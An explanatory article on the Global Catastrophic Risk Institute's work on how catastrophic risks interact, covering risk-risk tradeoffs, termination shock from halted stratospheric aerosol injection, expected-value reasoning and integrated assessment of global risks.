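# The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute on how catastrophic risks interact

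## What GCRI means by interacting risks

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) is a small nonprofit think tank that studies events that could harm or destroy human civilization worldwide, such as nuclear war, pandemics, climate change, asteroid collisions and runaway artificial intelligence. Seth Baum and Tony Barrett founded it in 2011. According to GCRI, they met at a conference of the Society for Risk Analysis, the main professional body for people who study risk. The core team peaked at five in 2021 and 2022. Barrett left for a post in the US Department of Homeland Security in late 2024, leaving Baum as the only core member. In GCRI's *2024 Annual Report* (2024), Baum wrote that the field had more interest in work on single risks than in GCRI's agenda of studying them together, though he took full responsibility for the institute's size.

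A global catastrophic risk is the risk of an event that would significantly harm or destroy human civilization at the global scale. This definition sets no threshold for harm, and writers in the field have proposed very different ones. Baum and Barrett (2018), in *Towards an Integrated Assessment of Global Catastrophic Risk*, cite one author who requires the death of a quarter of humanity and two others who put the minimum between ten thousand and ten million deaths. Baum and Barrett consider such cut-offs arbitrary because they care about the effect on the long-run course of civilization. Baum (2015) explained on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for discussing how to do the most good with limited resources, that GCRI concentrates on catastrophes that could cause major permanent harm. This brings the term close to "existential risk", which some writers use only for human extinction and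 others, following the philosopher Nick Bostrom, use for anything that permanently reduces humanity's potential.

### The kinds of interaction

Researchers commonly study these risks separately, with one group working on pandemics and another on nuclear war, so their results have to be combined afterwards to assess the overall danger. In *Double Catastrophe*, Baum, Maher and Haqq-Misra (2013) objected that this leaves out how catastrophes, and the measures against them, affect one another. The paper opens with a general list of interactions, but most of it concerns a single scenario, in which a societal collapse halts a geoengineering scheme. It criticizes a research habit and names nobody who defends that habit as a principle. GCRI does not oppose specialist work. The summary of Baum (2021), *Accounting for Violent Conflict Risk in Planetary Defense Decisions*, accepts that work on particular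 risks is necessary but describes an "acute shortage of cross-cutting analysis".

Some risks interact because one catastrophe can cause another, as climate change causes biodiversity loss. An analyst who studies only climate change will undervalue a cut in emissions by leaving out the species it saves.

Two catastrophes can also do more harm close together than years apart, because the second strikes people who have already lost food stocks, institutions or trading partners. Baum and colleagues cite Tonn and MacGregor, who described a "singular chain of events" in which several smaller disasters combine to cause human extinction. But when Baum, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) returned to that work in *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization*, they took it to show that extinction is difficult to reach without one decisive catastrophe, and they found the reasoning compelling. Disasters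 may well compound, then, without being likely to cause extinction.

Sometimes one catastrophe partly offsets another. Smoke from cities burning in a nuclear war would rise into the atmosphere, block sunlight and cool the surface, an effect called nuclear winter. If this happened during intense global warming, the average temperature would be more moderate. But nuclear winter would also reduce sunlight and precipitation for years, and a warmer starting climate would not make up for the light that crops lost.

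Other interactions arise from what people do about the risks. A risk-risk tradeoff is an action that lowers one risk and raises another. The 2013 example is nuclear electricity, which reduces greenhouse gas emissions but increases the proliferation of nuclear weapons. Identifying a tradeoff doesn't mean rejecting the action. Baum (2026) gives citizen opposition to nuclear power as an example of harmful advocacy, rooted in misperceptions about the risks of different energy sources. But in *Risk-Risk Tradeoff Analysis of Nuclear Explosives for Asteroid Deflection*, Baum (2019) leaned against a different use of nuclear technology. Nuclear explosives could push an asteroid off a collision course with Earth, but a policy of relying on them could raise the risk of nuclear war and other violent conflict. Baum judged, with low confidence, that the policy would tend to increase risk on balance.

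A risk-risk synergy is an action that lowers several risks at once. Stockpiling food is the clearest example, because it helps survivors whether a war, a volcano or an asteroid has ruined the harvest. Baum and colleagues also list isolated refuges for people, seed banks and space colonization. In *A Conversation with Seth Baum on October 2, 2013* (2013), interview notes by the charity evaluator GiveWell, Baum reports a general consensus that grain stores or bunkers on Earth are likely to be more cost-effective than putting more people in space, at least over a span of decades.

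Some protective measures help against fewer kinds of disaster than others. Baum and Barrett note that spare capacity in supply chains helps in any disaster that damages factories, suspends shipping or takes away workers, while hardening electricity grids helps against little besides solar storms and the electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear weapon. Resilience, the ability of a society to keep functioning through a disaster or to recover from it, does not help if the initial event kills everyone.

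Synergies are easier to analyze than tradeoffs. If a grain store would help after either a nuclear war or a volcanic eruption, its builders have less need to know which risk is bigger, though they still need rough estimates of both to decide whether the money would do more good elsewhere. In a tradeoff, the right choice can depend entirely on the relative sizes of the risks. Baum's verdict on nuclear deflection would reverse if the estimated risk of an asteroid strike were high enough or the estimated risk of war were low enough.

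### What addition misses

Suppose a pandemic and a nuclear war each have a 10% chance of happening over some period. These figures are illustrative, not GCRI estimates. If the two are independent, the chance of both is 10% of 10%, or 1%, and the chance of at least one is 10% + 10% − 1% = 19%. Simply adding the two risks gives 20%, which is slightly too high because it double-counts the case where both happen.

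Now suppose that the overall chance of nuclear war is still 10%, but war occurs in half of the cases in which there is a pandemic. The chance of both rises to 5%, and the chance of at least one falls to 10 + 10 − 5 = 15%.

| Outcome | Independent risks | Linked risks |
|---|---|---|
| Neither catastrophe | 81% | 85% |
| Exactly one | 18% | 10% |
| Both | 1% | 5% |
| At least one | 19% | 15% |

People in the linked world are more likely to escape both disasters, but they are also five times as likely to suffer both. The link increases expected harm only if the two disasters do more damage together than they would separately. Count either catastrophe alone as one unit of harm, and call the harm of both together H. Expected harm is then 0.18 + 0.01H for independent risks and 0.10 + 0.05H for linked ones. The two are equal when H is 2, the sum of the separate harms. If H is 10, expected harm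 is 0.28 in the independent case and 0.60 in the linked one, even though the linked case has a lower chance of any catastrophe. If the disasters partly offset each other, so that H is only 1.5, the link slightly reduces expected harm, from 0.195 to 0.175.

This reasoning depends heavily on holding the overall chance of nuclear war at 10%, which is reasonable if the estimate already includes wars that pandemics help to start. But suppose the estimate covers only times without a pandemic, so that war has a 10% chance without a pandemic and a 50% chance with one. The overall chance of war is then 14%, the chance of both catastrophes is 5%, and the chance of at least one is still 19%. The link now raises the chance of both catastrophes without reducing the chance of at least one. Separate estimates of 10% for each catastrophe fit all three situations, so a reader can't tell from them which one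 holds.

### Why severity counts for so much

GCRI's concern with the worst cases comes from its ethics. Baum and Barrett start from expected value maximization, the view that the best action is the one whose possible consequences, weighted by their probabilities, have the greatest total value. They write the expected value of an action *a* as

EV(a) = Σ P(c) ∫∫ V(c, s, t) ds dt

where the sum runs over the possible consequences *c*, P(c) is the probability of each, and V is its value at a point in space *s* and time *t*. Value is in turn utility, roughly welfare, multiplied by a discount factor between 0 and 1. Baum and Barrett set the discount factor to 1 throughout. A year of good life a million years from now then counts for as much as a year of good life today.

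On that assumption, the future far outweighs the present. Baum and Barrett estimate that Earth will stay habitable for about another billion years. The 2013 paper gave a figure of five billion, but the argument depends only on the period being very long. If humanity spread into space, there would be even more to lose. The severity of a catastrophe therefore depends mostly on what happens afterward, and Baum and Barrett distinguish three courses that events could take.

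In extinction, all later human welfare is lost. In survival without recovery, some people live on in a diminished state until the planet becomes uninhabitable, and the loss is nearly as great. In recovery, civilization returns to roughly its present level. This could still involve billions of deaths and would probably delay any larger achievements, but most future welfare is preserved. The 2013 paper treats extinction and survival without recovery together as the permanent destruction of advanced technological civilization. On this view, interactions between risks matter so much because survivors who could have rebuilt after one disaster might fail to do so after two.

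It also puts Baum and Barrett at odds with a famous argument by the philosopher Derek Parfit. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit compared three outcomes, which EA Forum's *Derek Parfit* lists as peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. He thought most people see the greater difference between peace and the 99% war, but he held that it lies between the 99% war and the total one, because only the total war prevents all future generations from being born. Baum and Barrett reply that this assumes the surviving 1% would quickly rebuild, with no long-term loss. If the survivors never rebuilt, the 99% war could be a loss comparable to extinction.

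The strength of Parfit's argument depends on how likely survivors are to recover. If they have a 90% chance, a war that kills 99% of people has a tenth of the expected loss of extinction. This assumes that permanent collapse is about as bad as extinction and ignores the harm from delayed recovery. A tenth is far more than Parfit's comparison suggests, but the difference between 99% and 100% is still larger than the difference between peace and 99%. His ordering fails only if recovery is less likely than not.

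The evidence on that point is thin and mixed. One per cent of today's population is some 80 million people, far more than the estimates of a minimum viable human population that Baum and colleagues collected in 2019, which run from 150 to 40,000. But survivors scattered in small groups might be too far apart to have children together. They would inherit improved grain varieties and libraries that explain how to farm, but also damaged soils and depleted phosphorus. If agriculture did not return fairly soon, the wait could be long, because humans have had roughly their present mental abilities through three warm periods between ice ages and developed farming in only one of them. Baum and Barrett are right that quick recovery should be argued for and not assumed, though this evidence does not establish that recovery is unlikely.

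Baum and Barrett make the same criticism of Bostrom, who played down the 1918 influenza and the two world wars because they barely show on a graph of world population. They argue that such events should be compared with the course history would have taken without them, and that a small loss becomes a large one if it persists for millions of years. Taken far enough, this reasoning could blur the line between *global* catastrophes and smaller events. Baum and Barrett say that saving one life for certain might be preferable to a one-in-ten-billion chance of preventing extinction, but they leave the question open.

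The philosopher David Thorstad raises a different difficulty for arguments that rest on an immense future. He argues in *High Risk, Low Reward* that survivors of this century's dangers must still face the next century's. Suppose the risk of extinction is the same in every century and every century lived through has the same value. Removing a given fraction of this century's risk is then worth only that fraction of one century, however high the risk. If centuries grow steadily more valuable, the benefit is larger but shrinks as the risk rises. At a risk of 20% per century, it can never exceed five times the value of the present century. The billion-year future gets its full weight only if the risk soon drops to a low level and stays there, which Thorstad thinks unlikely. In their 2019 paper, Baum and colleagues also doubt that civilization would last a billion years in its present form, though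 they think it might transform itself or spread into space before then.

Part of GCRI's case holds even if Thorstad is right. Baum and Barrett accept that someone who heavily discounts the future can still have strong reason to prevent a global catastrophe, especially when their own decisions affect the odds. Their example is President Kennedy during the Cuban missile crisis. He reportedly told a friend that such decisions would be easy if not for the people who had not lived yet, but Baum and Barrett say his choice would have been incredibly difficult anyway.

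## Geoengineering halted by a collapse: the double catastrophe

Stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI) would cool the Earth by continually adding reflective particles to the upper atmosphere, much as large volcanic eruptions do for a short time. Hartzmark and Shue (2026) note in their economic study, *The Geoengineering Put*, that Mount Pinatubo released about 20 million tons of sulfur dioxide in 1991 and cooled the planet by about 0.5 °C over the next two years. SAI would offset warming from greenhouse gases without removing the gases. If it stopped abruptly, temperatures would climb quickly toward the level they would have reached without it, which researchers call termination shock. In *Double Catastrophe*, Baum and colleagues ask what would happen if a societal collapse stopped SAI, so that termination shock struck people already struggling to survive.

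### From warming to termination shock

The scenario begins with climate change under continued high emissions. Extreme weather builds public support for drastic action, and scientists may see a dangerous threshold approaching, such as the collapse of a major ice sheet. SAI is attractive at this point because it is cheap, could be ready in roughly ten years, and would cool the surface soon afterward. Baum and colleagues cite an estimate of several billion dollars a year for full deployment. Hartzmark and Shue put it at $10 billion to $20 billion, which is still a small fraction of the investment needed to stop using fossil fuels.

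Once SAI is masking a lot of warming, governments have a strong reason to keep it going. Baum and colleagues (2013) cite simulations in which temperatures rise by about 2 °C per decade after a halt, ten times the rate of warming at the time. That figure assumes a large program. In *The Risk of Termination Shock From Solar Geoengineering* (2018), Parker and Irvine estimate that about half of the eventual warming would arrive within a decade, so a rise of 2 °C in ten years would mean that SAI had been masking about 4 °C. In *Economic assessment of SRM under socio-political and geophysical tipping dynamics* (2026), Estrada, Bastien-Olvera and colleagues cite simulations in which all the masked warming returns within five to eight years, so masking 2 °C would be enough to produce the same rise. They also cite warming rates of 0.13 to 0.76 °C per year after a halt, which puts the 2013 figure,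 equivalent to 0.2 °C per year, toward the low end.

According to the 2013 paper, particles fall out of the stratosphere within about five years. Parker and Irvine give a more precise figure, an e-folding time of about one year, meaning that roughly 37% of the particles remain after one year and less than 1% after five. Most of the cooling would therefore disappear in the first two years, but more than half of the particles would still be there after eight months.

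Because everyone would want to avoid this, Baum and colleagues think a halt is unlikely unless something destroys society's ability to continue. They define a collapse as any large-scale decline in a society's capabilities. The size of the collapse needed to halt SAI depends on who runs it. A lone actor, such as a small island state with a wealthy backer, might stop because it ran out of money, changed its government or gave in to foreign pressure. But other societies would still be intact and could restart SAI, even if only to phase it out gradually. A broad coalition would be much harder to stop, because many of its members could continue alone. Only a catastrophe that disabled all of them would end the program, and nobody would then be able to restart it.

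Baum and colleagues think neither World War II nor the combination of World War I and the 1918 influenza would have been large enough to halt geoengineering, because the United States and other industrial countries kept their technological capacity. A future pandemic could be worse, since travel spreads disease faster and biotechnology makes new pathogens easier to design. A nuclear war between the United States and Russia could also halt geoengineering, perhaps after terrorists set off a bomb that one side mistook for an attack by the other.

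To show how termination shock could kill the survivors of an earlier catastrophe, Baum and colleagues imagine a pandemic that kills a large share of humanity and ends trade between regions. Remote farming communities would have the best chance of surviving, since people in bunkers may lack the skills to support themselves. Yields would fall as fertilizer and fuel ran out, but humans have lived without heavily mechanized farming for most of history, so these communities could presumably cope. Termination shock would then bring more heat waves, and a few very hot days while crops are seeding or fruiting can ruin a harvest. Food stored in good years could feed the communities through some of the bad ones.

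The speed of the warming would be harder to manage. The crop best suited to a region might change every few years, and farmers would have no climate forecasts to help them choose and perhaps no seed for the right crop. In the extreme case, no existing crop would survive the season. Baum and colleagues call this a crude sketch and accept that survivors might adapt and even build a stronger civilization. They say only that they cannot rule out human extinction.

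After a nuclear war, nuclear winter would set in quickly, while the SAI particles would disappear more gradually. Baum and colleagues therefore expect temperatures to fall sharply, then rise sharply as the soot and the particles clear. The climate scientist Alan Robock wrote on a mailing list in 2022 that the soot would last for many years and overwhelm any effect of SAI or its termination. Simulations described in the science magazine Eos show cooling of nearly 10 °C after two or three years, although Jon Reisner of Los Alamos National Laboratory told the magazine that the climate effect of a nuclear exchange was unresolved.

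If Robock is right, nuclear war is a poor example of a double catastrophe, because most of the harm would occur with or without SAI. Even without SAI, the climate would become hot again once the soot cleared. SAI would make the starting climate colder and the temperature swing larger, but Tang and Kemp (2021), in *A Fate Worse Than Warming?*, found no study that had modeled nuclear war and SAI together. A pandemic fits the scenario better, since it could cripple society without cooling the planet.

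### When SAI would lower the risk

Baum and colleagues judge SAI by its effect on the probability of permanent destruction (PD), because that outcome dominates their expected value calculations. They define the decision value of SAI as

DV = P(PD | no SAI) − P(PD | SAI)

and recommend SAI if DV is positive. A world without SAI faces either climate change alone (R) or climate change with a collapse (C). In a world with SAI, the program may continue successfully (S), halt without a collapse (A), or halt because of a collapse (D). Adding up the cases in each world gives

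P(PD | no SAI) = P(R)P(PD|R) + P(C)P(PD|C)

P(PD | SAI) = P(S)P(PD|S) + P(D)P(PD|D) + P(A)P(PD|A)

Subtracting the second line from the first gives the paper's equation 6.

Three assumptions shorten this. Successful SAI never destroys civilization, so P(PD|S) is zero. A halt without a collapse is rare enough to ignore, so P(A) is zero. The same collapses happen with or without SAI, so P(C) equals P(D). That leaves

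DV = P(R)P(PD|R) − P(D)[P(PD|D) − P(PD|C)]

SAI removes the danger from climate change alone but makes a collapse more dangerous, and the rule compares the two effects.

The paper's equation 7 expresses the same idea through D\*, the collapses that would destroy civilization only if SAI had been running:

DV ≈ P(R)P(PD|R) − P(D\*)P(PD|D)

The last factor, the probability of destruction, is 1 for collapses in D\* because every one of them destroys civilization when SAI is running. Using the average for all collapses instead would discount the danger twice.

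To illustrate the rule with invented numbers, suppose that climate change alone has a 0.5% chance of causing permanent destruction, a collapse without SAI has a 10% chance, and the same collapse with SAI has a 20% chance. Let P(R) be 1 − P(D).

| | P(D) = 2% | P(D) = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Risk that SAI removes | 0.0049 | 0.0045 |
| Risk that SAI adds | 0.0020 | 0.0100 |
| DV | +0.0029 | −0.0055 |

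SAI lowers the risk if the chance of a collapse is 2% and raises it if the chance is 10%, with a break-even point near 4.8%. An analyst who considered only climate risk would favor SAI whatever the chance of a collapse, because they would count only the 0.5% chance of permanent destruction that it removes.

The break-even point is sensitive to the inputs. Halstead (2018), in *Stratospheric aerosol injection research and existential risk*, puts the arguable existential risk from climate change between less than 1% and 3.5%. If P(PD|R) is 3.5% and the other inputs stay the same, SAI lowers the risk unless the chance of a collapse exceeds about 26%. The extra danger from termination shock matters just as much. If termination shock raises the chance that a collapse is permanent from 10% to only 12%, the break-even point rises from 4.8% to 20%.

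Baum and colleagues give reasons why that extra danger might be small. A society that SAI had spared from gradual warming could be stronger when the collapse came. Some of the worst effects of climate change, such as the loss of ice sheets, occur only after long periods of heat, so survivors might avoid them by eventually restarting SAI. Baum and colleagues still think it reasonable to assume that termination shock would make a collapse worse, but they have no estimate of how much.

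The most doubtful assumption is that SAI does not change the chance of a collapse. Suppose that chance is 2% without SAI. With the example's other figures, the total risk of permanent destruction is 0.98 × 0.005 + 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.0069. With SAI, the risk is 0.2 times the new chance of a collapse, so SAI does net harm if it raises that chance above 3.45%. If the chance is 10% without SAI, SAI does net good by lowering it below 7.25%.

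SAI could help societies withstand wars and pandemics, but it could also cause a war, for example if hot countries in South Asia and Africa cooled the planet when Russia preferred it warmer. Tang and Kemp add that states might develop ways to counteract SAI, or quarrel over which droughts it had caused, and they think the chance of escalation can't be predicted. Participants in a 2023 workshop at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge concluded that reflecting sunlight could both add to and reduce global catastrophic risk, but that there was too much uncertainty for a complete assessment. Baum and colleagues mention these effects in their conclusion as a subject for future research, although they could reverse the paper's result.

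### How easily SAI could stop

Parker and Irvine object that researchers had studied the damage from termination shock but largely neglected its likelihood, though they name the 2013 paper as an exception. They argue that a shock would occur only if SAI were masking substantial warming, stopped suddenly and stayed off for many months. Halting a program that provided only a few tenths of a degree of cooling would cause too little warming to count as a termination shock. With a larger program, the lingering particles and the slow warming of the oceans would give operators several months to restart. SRM360's *Termination shock*, a graphic based on simulations by Farley and colleagues (2024), also indicates that restarting within a few months would avoid the rapid warming.

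Money would also be unlikely to run out. Parker and Irvine calculate that world output would have to fall by more than 90% before SAI cost the 20 largest economies over 1% of what remained. China or the United States could lose 70% of its output and still pay for SAI alone with about 1% of the rest. By comparison, they report that European output fell by 13% in World War I and the influenza pandemic combined, and by 21% in World War II. This agrees with the 2013 judgment that neither war would have been enough to halt geoengineering.

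Political opponents would also struggle to end SAI if several countries could run it, since they would have to stop every one of those countries. They would probably prefer a gradual exit anyway. Parker and Irvine compare them to opponents of a nuclear power plant, who want it decommissioned safely rather than allowed to melt down.

This supports setting P(A) near zero, provided several countries maintain the equipment. It also reduces P(D), because backups would keep SAI running through regional disasters. If they did so in half of the collapses in the 10% example, and those collapses were then no more dangerous than without SAI, DV would improve from −0.0055 to −0.0005, almost the break-even point.

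Parker and Irvine accept that a global nuclear war or an unprecedented pandemic could still end SAI, and they find the 2013 account of what might follow compelling. They reply that SAI is not unique, because survivors would also suffer from the loss of modern farming and healthcare. But survivors would lose those whether or not SAI had been running, so that harm raises P(PD|C) and P(PD|D) alike and does not remove the extra danger from termination shock.

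Tang and Kemp doubt that governments would restart SAI even when they could afford to. They cite an estimate that three billion more doses of COVID-19 vaccine would have brought $17.4 trillion in benefits for at most $120 billion, yet production stayed low. After a nuclear war or a severe pandemic, governments would have more immediate problems than the temperature several years later. The vaccine case shows that states don't always act even when the benefits far exceed the cost, though a threat of rapid warming might motivate them more than a missed benefit.

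They also consider a cause of collapse that the 2013 paper leaves out. A severe solar storm could damage power grids, satellites and aircraft electronics around the world, perhaps for months or years. SAI would depend on all three, and spare aircraft would not help much if the same storm disabled them. Tang and Kemp collect published estimates of the probability of such a storm over roughly a decade. These range from 0.46% to 20.3%, and the example's break-even point lies within that range.

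For nuclear war, they cite a model by Barrett, Baum and a colleague that puts the chance of an inadvertent war between the United States and Russia at 0.9% per year. At that rate, the cumulative chance passes 4.8% within six years, and an SAI program could last for many decades. But not every such war would halt SAI, and if one did, Robock's point about soot suggests that termination shock might add little to the harm.

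Tang and Kemp conclude that SAI contributes most to catastrophic risk through the latent danger of termination shock if another disaster stops the program. They consider this risk negligible for a small, well-coordinated program, but they expect countries to turn to SAI when warming is extreme and cooperation has failed. They do not decide whether SAI would be worse than climate change. Their paper strengthens the case that a collapse could stop SAI, but it does not estimate how many survivors termination shock would kill.

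### Economic models of a halt

Standard climate scenarios leave out wars, recessions and sudden changes of policy. In *Robust assessment of Solar Radiation Modification risks and uncertainties must include shocks*, Sanderson, Baur and colleagues (2026) explain that this is acceptable for emissions because the climate responds to them so slowly that short events average out. But SAI would change temperatures within years, so a brief political crisis could have large effects. Their argument favors the method of the 2013 paper, which follows a particular chain of events.

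Estrada and colleagues include such a shock in an economic model by giving SAI a fixed chance of permanent failure each year. A yearly chance of 0.5% adds up to almost 40% over a century, and even 0.1% adds up to about 10%. These failures include wars and pandemics as well as technical and political breakdowns, so they don't all belong in P(A). If they all did, P(A) would be almost 40% in the first case, and a halt without a collapse would need only about a 0.7% chance of causing permanent destruction to cancel SAI's advantage in the 2% example. Ignoring P(A) is safe only if SAI is very reliable or civilization can almost certainly survive a halt.

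In the model, economic damage depends on both how much and how fast the planet warms. The chance of catastrophic losses reaches 50% when the warming rate is eight times a "safe" rate of 0.015 °C per year. With no emissions cuts and a rapid return of the masked warming, SAI reduces expected damage only if its yearly chance of failure is below about 0.5%. If the warming returns over 20 years, the limit rises to 4.5%.

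The amount of cooling also matters. Estrada and colleagues tested many combinations of failure rate and phase-out time. When SAI provided 0.3 °C of cooling and strong emissions cuts began in 2030, it increased expected damage in 9.7% of the combinations. When it provided 2 °C and emissions continued unchecked, the share was 95.9%. These percentages depend on the ranges of failure rates and phase-out times tested, and are not probabilities that SAI would fail.

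Hartzmark and Shue reach a more favorable result, with people better off under SAI in their main calculation, even though they also assume a 0.5% yearly chance of termination and allow no restart. In their model, SAI begins only when warming reaches 2 °C, and cheap clean energy or carbon removal often arrives before then. If SAI does begin, it prevents decades of damage before much hidden warming builds up. The result can reverse if termination is very likely and causes large losses even at moderate carbon levels.

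The disagreement comes largely from how much damage the studies assume. Estrada and colleagues set the catastrophic loss at 25% of world output for 3 °C of abrupt warming, and assume that once the risk of such losses has risen, it stays high for the rest of the century. Hartzmark and Shue assume a permanent productivity loss, on top of the damage from renewed warming, that reaches 12.5% at a carbon dioxide concentration of 800 parts per million, nearly twice today's level. Neither figure is based on direct evidence, because nobody has observed a termination shock.

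Both models calculate the cost of a halt without accounting for whether a collapse caused it, so their results are much more informative about A than about D. The 2013 argument depends on the size of P(PD|D) − P(PD|C), which remains a guess.

### What Baum and colleagues advise

Baum and colleagues most firmly recommend cutting greenhouse gas emissions. Cuts reduce climate damage if nobody uses SAI and make termination shock less severe if somebody does. They also limit ocean acidification, which SAI does not solve. Baum and colleagues acknowledge that cuts could do harm if they weakened the economy and left society more vulnerable to other shocks, but expect a net benefit.

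They leave open whether SAI would discourage emissions cuts or encourage them by frightening people. Hartzmark and Shue find that both effects can occur. In their main calculation, the prospect of SAI lowers today's optimal carbon tax by about 3.4%. But once SAI is masking enough warming, the danger of termination makes each additional ton of carbon more costly than it would be without SAI.

If countries use SAI, Baum and colleagues recommend spreading the capacity across regions and political systems, so that some groups can continue it when others fail. They also suggest using less aerosol, which would provide less cooling but make the termination shock milder. Parker and Irvine's analysis supports both measures, and the results from Estrada and colleagues support the second.

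A gradual exit would take longer than some planners allow. *A proposal for the safety and controllability requirements* (2026) calls for SAI systems that operators can phase down over years to a decade. Parker and Irvine calculate that phasing out each degree of cooling would take 50 years if the added warming were kept to 0.2 °C per decade. Phasing out a degree in one decade would add warming five times as fast.

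Baum and colleagues also favor self-sufficient communities in isolated places, with the skills and equipment to farm and make machinery. Such communities would help after many kinds of disaster. To survive the double catastrophe, they would also have to withstand large, rapid changes in temperature.

The most contentious advice is that today's researchers should not develop SAI at all if future leaders could not be trusted to leave it unused. If SAI would raise the risk of permanent destruction, strict expected value reasoning favors enduring severe climate damage to avoid a small chance of something far worse. Baum and colleagues doubt that future leaders would accept that damage as conditions worsened, and they compare forgoing the research to Ulysses having himself tied to the mast before he heard the Sirens. Some official bodies have since moved in a similar direction for their own reasons.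 Hartzmark and Shue report that Germany's environment agency recommends an international agreement not to use geoengineering and, in principle, a ban on field experiments.

Halstead instead makes a tentative case for research focused on the security risks. Hartzmark and Shue point out that a country facing deadly heat may deploy SAI whatever others want, and that research could dissuade it only by showing that SAI would hurt it more than continued warming. Abstaining works if every capable country does it. If one country deploys SAI alone, the world could be left relying on the kind of operator that Baum and colleagues consider most likely to stop, with no other country ready to take over.

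## Assessing all the risks together, including those hard to quantify

A government or foundation that wants to protect civilization has to compare many possible actions across many risks, not just decide for or against SAI. Baum and Barrett proposed doing this with an integrated assessment, a single study of all the global catastrophic risks and the actions that could reduce them. In its simplest form, the assessment would identify the risks, how big they are, which actions can reduce them, and by how much.

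Baum and Barrett stress that the biggest risk is not always the best one to work on, because the available actions may be expensive or barely reduce it. They score an action *a* by its expected cost-effectiveness, adapting a formula of Barrett's:

ECE(a) = [P(GC) − P(GC | a)] × X / C(a)

P(GC) is the probability of a global catastrophe without action a, P(GC | a) is the probability with it, C(a) is its cost and X is the severity of a catastrophe. Comparing two actions doesn't require knowing X, because X multiplies both scores and cancels out. This helps when the loss might be astronomically large, though Baum and Barrett note some debate about whether X still cancels if it is infinite.

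The formula also treats every catastrophe as equally severe. Baum and Barrett acknowledge this and leave it to a fuller analysis, but it is a serious problem for studying interactions. In the earlier example, linking the pandemic and the nuclear war lowered the chance of at least one catastrophe from 19% to 15% and raised the chance of both from 1% to 5%. Under the formula, that link is an improvement even if the two disasters together are ten times as bad as one. The SAI decision rule avoids the problem by using only the probability of permanent destruction, which rises when recovery becomes less likely.

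### Choosing actions under a budget

With a fixed budget, the choice of actions becomes what mathematicians call a knapsack problem: which items have the greatest total value and still fit in the bag? Buying the most cost-effective action first doesn't always give the best answer. Suppose a funder has $100 million and three options, with invented figures:

| Action | Cost | Fall in probability of catastrophe | Fall per $10 million |
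|---|---|---|---|
| Grain stores | $60 million | 0.9 percentage points | 0.15 |
| Refuges | $50 million | 0.7 percentage points | 0.14 |
| Arms control | $50 million | 0.6 percentage points | 0.12 |

Grain stores give the most protection per dollar, but buying them leaves too little money for anything else. Refuges and arms control together use the whole budget and lower the probability by 1.3 points if their effects are additive.

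The effects of refuges and arms control might not add up, because refuges would help people recover from some of the same wars that arms control would prevent. If that overlap accounts for 0.5 points, the pair lowers the probability by only 0.7 + 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.8 points, and grain stores become the best purchase. Actions can also depend on each other. Survivors might starve if they had only seed or only tools, so an analyst who scored the two purchases separately would reject both.

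Baum and Barrett therefore revise their questions to ask how large the total risk from a system of linked risks is, and how much different sets of actions would reduce it, rather than assessing each risk and action separately. This is the right correction, but it makes the work much harder. Twenty independent actions require 20 estimates of effectiveness. If any of them might interact, there are 190 pairs to consider and more than a million possible combinations. An analyst who understands how the actions work could rule out most of these, but Baum and Barrett do not give a worked example of how to do so.

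They simplify the task by sorting the risks into environmental change, technology disasters, large-scale violence and natural disasters. One action often helps against several risks in the same group. For example, clean energy and diets with fewer animal products reduce both climate change and biodiversity loss, but do little about toxic industrial chemicals. Better relations between rival countries reduce the risk of both nuclear and biological war.

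Baum and Barrett also want researchers to consult the people who would have to act. If a government cannot take an action, the analyst should drop it. If officials are merely reluctant, the time and money needed to persuade them count toward the action's cost, C(a), which could make an apparently cheap action expensive.

### A synergy: resilience

Resilience is Baum and Barrett's main example of an action that reduces many risks at once, and they describe two ways to build it. The first is to keep civilization running through the disaster. Companies that rely on "just-in-time" deliveries hold little in reserve, so a break in one supply chain can quickly stop production elsewhere. Spare capacity gives them time to adjust. Planners can also find and protect the points on which a whole network depends, such as transformers in an electricity grid or ports in a shipping system.

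The other is to help people survive locally if global civilization fails anyway. Food stockpiles would replace ruined harvests, and they would also help if crops were intact but nobody could transport them. Ways of producing food locally without normal farming, which Baum has studied with the engineers David Denkenberger and Joshua Pearce, would help too.

### A tradeoff: nuclear explosives against asteroids

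In his 2019 study of asteroid deflection, Baum had to estimate how one policy would affect two very different risks. He asked how much nuclear deflection would add to other deflection methods, rather than comparing it with no defense at all. The other methods are less controversial and could handle many missions. He found that nuclear explosives might be necessary only for the largest and most imminent collisions, which would be extremely destructive but are rare.

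He then considered whether a deflection program would impede nuclear disarmament or make nuclear attacks more likely. An explosive kept for asteroids is physically the same as a weapon. But the effect on conflict is hard to determine because nuclear weapons make major wars more severe but may also deter countries from starting them. If the deterrent effect is larger, a program that preserved some weapons could reduce the risks of both war and asteroid impact.

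A small effect on the chance of nuclear war could determine whether a nuclear deflection program does more good than harm. Suppose, for illustration, that the program removes a 1-in-100,000 chance of a catastrophic impact this century, and that the chance of an equally destructive nuclear war is 10%. The program does net harm if it raises the chance of war above 10.001%, and nobody can measure the politics of disarmament that precisely.

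Baum had low confidence in his view that nuclear deflection would tend to increase risk, and he thought the framework was more valuable than any particular number. He suggested that the same kind of analysis could apply to proposals for global government, which might improve international cooperation but also increase the risk of totalitarian rule.

Even the asteroid side of the calculation is incomplete. Baum and Barrett describe a study by Reinhardt and colleagues (2016) that estimated the probability of an impact releasing at least 200 megatons of energy, taking into account the asteroid's size, speed, angle and density and the density of the ground. Reinhardt and colleagues found that an asteroid only 300 meters across could release that much energy, and that most of the risk came from asteroids between 300 meters and one kilometer. Earlier studies had put the minimum size at one kilometer.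 But energy does not measure human harm, and it is unclear what a 200-megaton impact would do to civilization. Baum and Barrett consider the aftermath of catastrophes the largest area of uncertainty in the field.

### Threats with very little data

Risk analysts focus on reducing the probability and size of losses, while resilience specialists try to keep a system's critical functions going by helping it absorb a shock, adapt or recover. Some specialists prefer to build resilience against threats that nobody can identify or quantify, because risk analysis seems to need numbers. Baum (2015), in *Risk and resilience for unknown, unquantifiable, systemic, and unlikely/catastrophic threats*, argued that the two approaches are about equally suitable for such threats.

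Baum accepts that neither approach can deal with a threat about which there is no information. But he argues that such threats are rare, and gives the example of Venice during the Black Death. According to GCRI's summary of the paper, the Venetians did not know that bacteria caused the plague, but they knew that it was killing many people and that something was spreading it. They responded by quarantining incoming ships, which Baum counts as both risk management and resilience.

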